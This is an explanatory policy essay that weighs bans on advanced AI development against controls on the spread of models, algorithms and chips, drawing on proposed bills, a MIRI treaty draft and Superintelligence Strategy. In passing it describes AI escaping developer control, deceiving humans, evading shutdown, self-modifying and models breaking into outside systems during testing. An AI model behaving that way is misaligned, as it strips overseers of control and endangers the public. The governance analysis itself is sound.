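# Restricting AI Development or Restricting the Spread of Models, Algorithms and Chips

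## What can be restricted, and whom a restriction binds

Governments that fear catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence can try to stop or slow the creation of more capable AI systems. Alternatively, they can let companies keep creating them but control who obtains the finished models, the methods behind them, and the specialised chips that train and run them. People who favour controls on access are mostly worried about terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. People who favour limits on creation often share that worry, and many also fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape the control of the company that built it.

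Both approaches have advocates in the United States. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have proposed limiting access to prevent misuse, by tracking advanced chips, securing dangerous models and building safeguards into them. Congress has enacted neither proposal. In *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules from late November 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and says several bills for mandatory audits and testing have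 yet to become law. Chips are the exception, because Washington has restricted their export to China since October 2022.

### How a model comes to exist and reach a user

Algorithmic insights are ideas about how to design and train a model, and they are separate from any particular model built with them. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design that helps a model pick out the relevant parts of its input and that most leading models now use. Its inventors needed about as much data and computing power as researchers already had, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so the advance came from the idea itself.

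Chips can also be restricted. Computing power, or "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, which many developers rent from cloud companies. The first stage of training uses the most compute, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network whenever the model makes a mistake. A second stage, which uses less compute and more human labour, refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

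Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that record the strengths of the connections in its network, which are stored as a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, and running a single copy takes little compute compared with training. Much of the argument about access therefore concerns the weights.

A developer can host a trained model, publish it, or keep it in-house. Users reach a hosted model over the internet while the file stays with the developer, who can filter requests and watch for abuse. If the developer publishes the model as open-weight, anyone can download the file. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. A company can also use a model internally, and outsiders know little about such use.

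A developer can copy part of a hosted model's ability without obtaining the model file, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation needs an existing model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the most capable systems, but it can make their abilities available to many more people.

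### Three questions to ask of any rule

A government could intervene at any of these steps, but the choice of step doesn't determine what kind of intervention it is. That depends mostly on which act the rule forbids, whom it binds, and whether the capability would still come into existence if everyone bound by the rule obeyed it.

A development restriction forbids some of the work of creating more capable AI. It binds anyone who might do that work, and if it succeeds, the capability arrives late or never for everyone. A spread restriction, which many writers call nonproliferation, allows the capability to be created but limits who can obtain it. It binds people who hold a model, a method or a chip, who must guard it well and not pass it on.

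Restrictions on the spread of models, algorithms and chips usually bind different people from the ones they aim to stop. Terrorists do not apply for licences, so the rules fall on companies that obey the law, in the hope of leaving nothing within reach of people who don't.

A measure's label is a poor guide to what it restricts and whom it binds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet its draft text would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The table applies the three questions to five measures.

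| Measure | Act it forbids | Whom it binds | Does the capability still come into existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Training with more than a set amount of computation | Every developer, present or future | No, or much later |
| Security standard for weights | Leaving the weights open to theft | Developers who hold them | Yes |
| Test before release | Releasing an untested or failed model; in stricter versions, using or training it | Developers | Yes, unless the test can stop training |
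| Chip export licence | Shipping listed chips abroad without permission | Chip sellers, and through them foreign buyers | Yes, unless the exporting countries also stop building |
| Ban on publishing a training method | Disclosing the method | Researchers and their employers | Usually, in the hands of those who already know it |

The cap on training compute is the clearest development restriction of the five. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a chip), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. By their estimates,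 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could lawfully repeat either run. The rule would affect a hospital and a terrorist group alike, since neither can use a model that nobody has trained. But people could keep using existing models, including an attacker who had already downloaded one.

A legal text can include a FLOP threshold without capping training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government and share their safety test results if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but it did not forbid any training.

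A security standard for weights is also clearly a restriction on spread. The developer can still train the model, use it and sell access to it, and the law only requires it to keep hackers and disloyal employees from stealing the weights. A demanding standard might slow a small laboratory down as a side effect. In 2023 the American government was still only offering advice. Anne Neuberger, then a White House adviser, told CyberScoop in *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that officials had briefed leading AI firms on defending their models against theft and leaks.

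### Three measures that depend on their wording

The effect of a required test depends on what the developer may not do until the model passes. If the law restricts only public release, a company whose model fails may still use it in-house for any purpose. The Senate talks of September 2026 leaned toward restricting only release. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, reports that negotiators discussed government auditors who would test companies' products, and a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it deemed unsafe.

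Other proposals would apply earlier. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Including internal deployment closes a large gap, because some dangers arise before release. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model used inside the company that developed it may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights. Even this proposal, however, covers only models that have already been trained.

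California's proposals go further. Experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that companies undergo independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Both are only recommendations so far, but the cap would restrict development directly, and the testing rule would too if the eventual law let officials halt a training run that failed the tests.

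Two federal proposals also differ in whether the government could restrict development or release. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, a Business Today article based on a Politico report, describes a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that would let the government block release or deployment. The government could do so only through a federal judge, and only for an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or severely injured. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model's "development, deployment or internal use" on its own authority. It evidently, and rightly, treats these as three separate acts.

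The timing of a test matters even more for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers analyse risks before they begin building, because they cannot revise some design and training choices once the weights are public.

With chip export licences, the difficulty is instead deciding whose capability the third question is about. The American rule of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the tools for making such chips, while American companies continued training. From the American perspective, the rule restricts spread because it keeps an existing capability from reaching China, but for a Chinese laboratory short of chips, it limits development.

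A chip export licence serves a different purpose when the exporting country also halts AI development at home. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, member states stop large training runs and use export controls to keep chips, which governments can count and withhold, from countries outside the agreement that might continue. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes much the same arrangement, with legal limits on computation for signatories and restricted access to high-end hardware for everyone else. Classifying a chip control therefore requires looking at what the exporting country permits its own companies to do. In late 2026, members of Congress were pressing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those would be restrictions on spread, because there was no federal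 cap on training at home.

The United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, which is a partial precedent for banning publication of an AI training method. A rule that forbids only disclosure is a restriction on spread, because the laboratory that found the method can keep using it while its competitors have to find it for themselves. But AI laboratories build on each other's published work, such as the transformer. A secrecy rule broad enough to stop developers learning from one another would probably slow the whole field, and a government could write one for that purpose. Scher and colleagues' treaty prohibits the research itself where it advances toward superintelligence, rather than relying on secrecy, so it is clearly meant to restrict development.

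### Restricting the frontier or restricting a fixed level of ability

Rules also differ in whether the level of capability they target changes over time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls a policy aim a frontier target if it concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. Her example is a government that wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI. It can watch only the few largest and most expensive projects. A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. For this kind of target, the government has to worry about every system at or above that level, and each year more people can afford one.

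Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that the resources needed for a given AI capability shrink in a similar way, and that the capability often becomes widely available only a couple of years after it first appears. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

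The same restriction can work for one target but not another. Toner considers chip export controls useless for preventing anyone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (GPUs are the usual kind of AI chip), but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of players who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

A fixed compute cap restricts frontier development less each year, because improved methods get more ability from the same number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the most their treaty would allow, would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then fall below the treaty's threshold for monitoring. This is a large part of why they would restrict research as well as training. Aguirre would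 let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve.

### Non-state actors and rival states

"Keeping AI out of the wrong hands" can mean keeping it from a terrorist cell or from the government of China, which are very different problems. Non-state actors can rarely spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model of their own, so they depend on models that others have built and then published, sold or lost. A rival state can build its own. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

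A control that delays a government may do nothing to stop a lone attacker, and vice versa. The 2022 chip rule applied to data-centre chips and exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips, which makes sense if the worry is a national AI industry. It does not stop a lone attacker in another country from running a downloaded model on a gaming computer. Identity checks on the customers of a hosted model could stop that attacker from using the best systems, but would barely hinder a government with its own laboratories. Security for model weights is relevant to both kinds of actor, since Sastry and colleagues count criminal enterprises and hostile states among the possible thieves. However, a standard that keeps out a criminal gang may well not keep out an intelligence service.

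## The case for restricting development itself

Keeping an AI system away from terrorists, thieves and rival governments only helps if somebody can hold it safely. People who want to restrict development doubt that anybody could, once a system is far more capable than its operators. If its developer cannot control it, the system endangers everyone from the moment it exists, however well the developer guards the weights.

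Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the bleakest version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers do not write a model's goals line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from its weights what it would do if people could no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system smarter than humanity to pursue and achieve something other than human survival.

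Some people inside the leading companies agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is more hopeful and continues to build frontier models, but it also warned in *When AI builds itself* that humans might be more likely to lose control if AI systems could fully build their own successors.

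People who worry mainly about terrorists also have a reason to restrict development, because nobody can steal, publish or copy a capability that nobody has created. Once a model exists, a single leak could put it within reach of many people, since running it takes so little hardware. This argument doesn't assume that AI could escape human control, but it is weaker than the one that does. If a developer can control a system, halting development gives up all the system's legitimate uses to prevent a leak that good security might have prevented anyway.

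### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop almost all AI research and development, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before its developers lose control. In their view, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, outlines how to do this. They describe the measures as first-draft sketches and guesses by people who are not experts in international law.

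Yudkowsky and Soares would begin by stopping production of new AI chips. Only a few firms can make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and one key machine comes only from the Dutch company ASML. They think even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Factories could keep making phone chips while inspectors checked that none of their chips were specialised for AI. Existing AI chips could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, but inspectors would need physical access to the data centres to confirm that nobody was using the chips for research.

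Governments would also have to find every data centre large enough to train a frontier model. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and each chip draws about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can spot the buildings, their heat and their transmission lines. A government that hid the chips inside a mountain would still have to supply the power. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker, could run about 10,000 advanced chips on roughly one tanker truck of diesel a day.

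They expect detection to work for as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. The plan depends on this condition, but they do not propose the figure as a legal limit. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI does propose a legal limit, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The most unusual part of the plan is its limits on research. Governments would outlaw certain AI experiments and the publication of certain findings, possibly by requiring an export licence to share them. The restricted work can look like ordinary engineering. The authors' examples of algorithmic progress include FlashAttention, which performs a particular set of calculations more efficiently on AI chips. They estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they allow that the number could be much higher. They expect the law to deter most of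 these people. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

The halt would apply to chipmakers, data-centre operators and researchers everywhere as soon as governments agreed to it. Most other proposals for regulating AI would impose restrictions only after a model failed a test.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

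The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI in the United States.

The definition of superintelligence became narrower before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September 2026, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably have included models already on the market. When they introduced the bill later that month, their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

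The bill would bar any person or company from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that it would also ban owning or funding one.

One problem with defining a ban by capability is that officials can only test a system that already exists. The bill partly addresses this by also banning systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

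The weapons provision has the same purpose as many restrictions on spread, but it denies the ability to everyone. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during testing, so the list could also cover existing models.

The temporary pause depends on computing power instead. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The threshold is ten times the MIRI treaty's cap, so a company could train a model like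 DeepSeek-R1 under the bill but not under the treaty.

The pause has no fixed end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by not staffing it. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered model and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline or destroyed.

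Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets.

Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its chances in the House and Senate have improved since Democrats won control of both in November. But President Trump could veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

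### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow frontier developers without stopping them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, offered what he called an early outline for legislation, built on five principles. Common Dreams (2026) summarises what each would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
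2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it deemed unsafe.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A company would have to meet set safety thresholds before making its models more advanced.

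The first three would mostly give outsiders information and a chance to intervene. The fourth and fifth restrict development most directly, since they would apply even to a company that never released anything.

Completing a new model would trigger the waiting period. AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each model speeds up work on the next, the time between models could shrink until people no longer understood what they were building. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the period.

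A 90-day wait would limit such a chain to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, even if development took no time. The rule would therefore have little effect while each generation still took many months, but would matter more as AI sped up the work. Developers could presumably keep using older models whose waiting period had ended.

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter version, which keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security around the weights and work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

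### Whether governments could enforce a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His claim that it is infeasible is more convincing about enforcement in the long run than about enforcement today. Training a frontier model still takes a huge building that uses a lot of power, and a few suppliers could cut off access to chips. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that major governments could find most of the relevant sites if they wanted to.

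That advantage would fade if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed falls threefold a year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the number that Cheyenne Mountain's own generators could power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that control gets harder every month and may eventually become impossible, which is why they propose limits on research.

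But research is much harder to police than a data centre, because satellites can't detect a few people testing an idea on a small number of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some researchers would carry on illegally, but argue that progress would still slow down if those people lost their funding and their law-abiding collaborators. That seems plausible for individuals, but much less so for a government running a secret programme with its own money and staff.

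Governments are also the most likely violators of a halt, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they may see superintelligence as a strategic asset. Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that leaders would hold back if they understood that superintelligence would kill them and their families. The halt they propose therefore depends on persuading governments that the danger is real, and inspections could not make up for a failure to do so.

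### The benefits and the lead

Amodei also objects that a halt would delay the great advances he expects AI to bring in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. In September, in remarks quoted by Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), he recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even a temporary pause could be fatal for patients waiting for a cure.

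Supporters of restriction reply that much of AI would remain available. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow existing models to keep running. Keeping these systems available would preserve some of AI's benefits but not all of them, because the rules might well forbid a future system that could find new cures.

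The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a halt would give up these benefits for nothing. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and argue that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who accepts their view has little reason to support any of the three designs, but anyone who gives the bleaker view even a modest chance may still prefer delay, because humanity can't recover from extinction as it can from a late cure.

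A long pause by the United States alone could also use up its whole lead over China, since Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He says democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Sanders and Casar would have the government seek international agreements and use export controls, but their domestic pause would not wait for other countries to join. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to this. He also said that relying on voluntary commitments, based on companies' own tolerance for risk, is "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about losing the lead to China.

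The blogger thezvi gives a better answer in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if a Chinese company catches up with a paused American one, that does not show it can push the frontier much further. Thezvi considers that risk manageable and notes that Amodei himself thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China.

How much the lead matters depends on whether anyone can control the system the race produces. A country that halts alone may give its rival an enormous advantage if the system can be controlled. If it can't, the winner gets nothing worth having, and Yudkowsky and Soares liken building such a system to loading a gun and putting it to one's own head. Disagreements about China therefore often stem from disagreements about whether the system can be controlled.

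A pause that every country joined would remove the China objection. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei has said he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would also accept an indefinite pause on those terms. It is a good question because two of Amodei's reasons for continuing, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if China stopped.

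### Whether slowing down is enough

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks companies can build it safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong.

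Other critics say his rules would not slow AI development much. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the back. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The length of the waiting periods supports his view, since they would allow four to six generations a year, which would be very fast if each were a large advance.

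Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to any system that judges models case by case. They argue that scientists can't reliably measure how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Only a halt like MIRI's avoids this problem. The problem is serious for Amodei's testing requirements and safety thresholds, though less so for the waiting period, which needs no test. It is equally serious for the Sanders–Casar bill, because once the pause ended, the new department would approve models one at a time using the same unreliable tests.

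Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei from the other direction, Freedom Bunker reports. He complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Both worries apply at least as strongly to a department that could order systems destroyed and companies dissolved.

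Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. In a post that Common Dreams quotes, he argued that people should now judge the company by its actions. By his count, Anthropic has so far supported one federal bill, the draft that would let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophe. Amodei says passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

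## The case for restricting spread and leaving research free

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share much of the fear behind proposals for a halt. They think humans would probably lose control of the result if AI systems took over AI research entirely and ran it at full speed. But they reject a moratorium. They argue that governments are unlikely to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability such as hacking, because armies want such abilities, and that if nobody can verify a treaty, each side will suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

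Their point about armies is stronger than their point about verification. They partly rebut the second point themselves, because they assume in their plan that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres.

They propose nonproliferation instead. Research would continue, but governments would keep its most dangerous products away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

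### Small groups and mass harm

Until now, mostly governments have been able to carry out very large attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to change that. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With AI, a similar group might get step-by-step help in designing a lethal pathogen, finding the materials to make it, and spreading it. By early 2025, some leading models without bioweapons safeguards outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks.

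Aum is a slightly awkward example, because the cult made a nerve agent and still killed far fewer people than a government could have. Learning how to make the weapon evidently wasn't its only obstacle. The argument is stronger for pathogens, because they copy themselves and even a clumsy release could spread around the world.

The other main worry is cyberattacks on infrastructure. Hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. In an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks said that terrorists may have a handful of competent hackers today but could one day run 100,000 hacking AIs at once. Somebody could also release an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. Nonproliferation is therefore also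 meant to prevent outsiders from causing a loss of control.

Governments don't restrict every technology that helps attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider restriction debatable. They would restrict it only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

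They put engineered pathogens in this last group because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a disease. They also include attacks on infrastructure, since power and water systems often run unpatched software for years. A web browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. Their test therefore supports restricting particular abilities rather than AI in general. Helen Toner, who prefers to use the adaptation buffer to build defences, doubts that such restrictions can work for long.

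### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Governments already limit access to the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. They track enriched uranium and plutonium, license exports of chemicals used to make nerve agents, and restrict who may handle dangerous pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues would adapt these controls to AI through three "levers": compute security, information security and AI security.

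Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is and stopping smugglers from moving it. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with good records might be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still in place. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could declare them broken and then resell them.

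The chips could do some of this work themselves. A chip can time signals from several known landmarks to estimate its position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. It could then shut down if someone had moved it without permission. Manufacturers could also make chips that need regular cryptographic approval to keep running, or that connect only to other approved chips. The authors want to add most of these features by updating the chips' built-in software, but don't expect them to stop all smuggling.

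They focus on chips because AI performance depends heavily on compute. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. This correlation is a good reason to think a group without many chips can't train a frontier model, but it matters much less if the group has downloaded one. Compute security could still limit the scale of an attack, since a terrorist with a few chips could question a model about viruses but couldn't run 100,000 AI hackers.

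Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them from hackers and from leaks by insiders. An employee might leak the weights because they believe everyone should have access to technology. Officials in a hostile country might pressure a visiting researcher to reveal secrets before leaving.

Some of the proposed measures are ordinary, such as locking screens automatically and closing the blinds during internal presentations. Companies would give access to the weights only to people who need it, and governments would let them vet job applicants more thoroughly. A company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, which might make thieves afraid to use the weights even if the announcement was false.

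None of this helps if a developer publishes the weights on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They accept that publishing weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and they don't oppose open-weight models in general. But because nobody can undo a release, they want independent testing before developers publish any model that might have such skills.

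AI security covers models that people can already use. Developers would train a model to refuse requests for help with terrorism, and filters would check requests and answers. "Circuit breakers" inside the model would interrupt it when its processing turned to weapons. Companies would also check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could use abilities that an anonymous user could not.

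Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The proposal favors legal liability over licensing, because best practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. If someone used a model to cause serious harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

In 2025 they considered safeguards of this kind fairly robust, because some systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. But a patient attacker needs only one success and can share the method. They don't rely on any single safeguard, and expect each layer to catch some of what the others miss. They also suggest ways to measure progress, such as counting the high-end chips whose location is unknown, or running a supervised trial to see whether amateurs with AI can make a powerful biological or cyber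 weapon.

The authors acknowledge that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution". They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. How much time it gives depends largely on how fast the cost of a dangerous capability falls.

### Why the target is terrorists and not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure against disloyal employees and well-funded terrorist groups. They consider security against the best intelligence services implausible and don't ask for it.

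Reaching that standard could take years of intense effort and damage the companies it was meant to protect. According to the paper, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their skills abroad. The rest would probably have to move to an isolated site, and rivals might take these measures as a sign that the United States was preparing to dominate them.

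The authors also think that theft by a rival superpower may be far less dangerous than publication. If China stole a model that could help make biological weapons, one more government would have it, whereas weights posted online would be available to everyone, including the people most likely to use such a weapon.

They propose that rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to giving its owner total dominance or escaping control. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and might include strikes on data centres as a last resort.

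Terrorists are less predictable than governments, so the authors would rather limit what terrorists can do than rely on deterring them. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that nonproliferation is "not about restricting access to other superpowers". He added that cutting China off from chips might eventually encourage it to invade Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

*Superintelligence Strategy* isn't entirely consistent about this. Its example of what chip inspectors should catch is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. A system that tracks every chip would be useful against both terrorists and China, so a government that built it for one purpose could easily use it for the other.

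Security that stops terrorists but not spies also leaves a gap. A government that steals a model may guard it badly, and terrorists could then steal it from that government. American security standards would not prevent the second theft. The plan works only if every country that builds or steals a dangerous model protects it from terrorists.

### What a narrower target saves

The main attraction of this approach is that most AI research and nearly all civilian use could continue. A company could train a larger model without asking permission, and a hospital could use it. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would require companies to stop training covered models during the pause. If AI turned out to be less dangerous than people feared, a government could drop the chip inspections and identity checks without having lost years of medical research. The restrictions would burden developers of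 open-weight models more than others, because some of them could no longer publish their best work.

The authors' wider strategy would still limit research, however, through foreign threats rather than domestic law. They call an attempt at fully automated AI research "currently ill-advised" and expect rival governments to deter such attempts by threatening sabotage. Eventually, they would like several countries to supervise a slow version of it together.

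Rules against spread would also bind relatively few organisations, mainly chip sellers, operators of large data centres and developers with frontier weights to protect. Identity checks would affect more people, but mainly those who wanted access to the most dangerous abilities. A halt that covered research would have to apply to anyone able to improve an algorithm.

The best argument for restricting only the spread of AI is that every government has a selfish reason to support it. A halt would require governments to give up something they want, whereas no government gains if terrorists obtain a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own nuclear material. An American programme helped contain the danger from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hendrycks and colleagues hope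 that China would guard its chips for similar reasons, though whether it would cooperate with the United States on this is a separate question.

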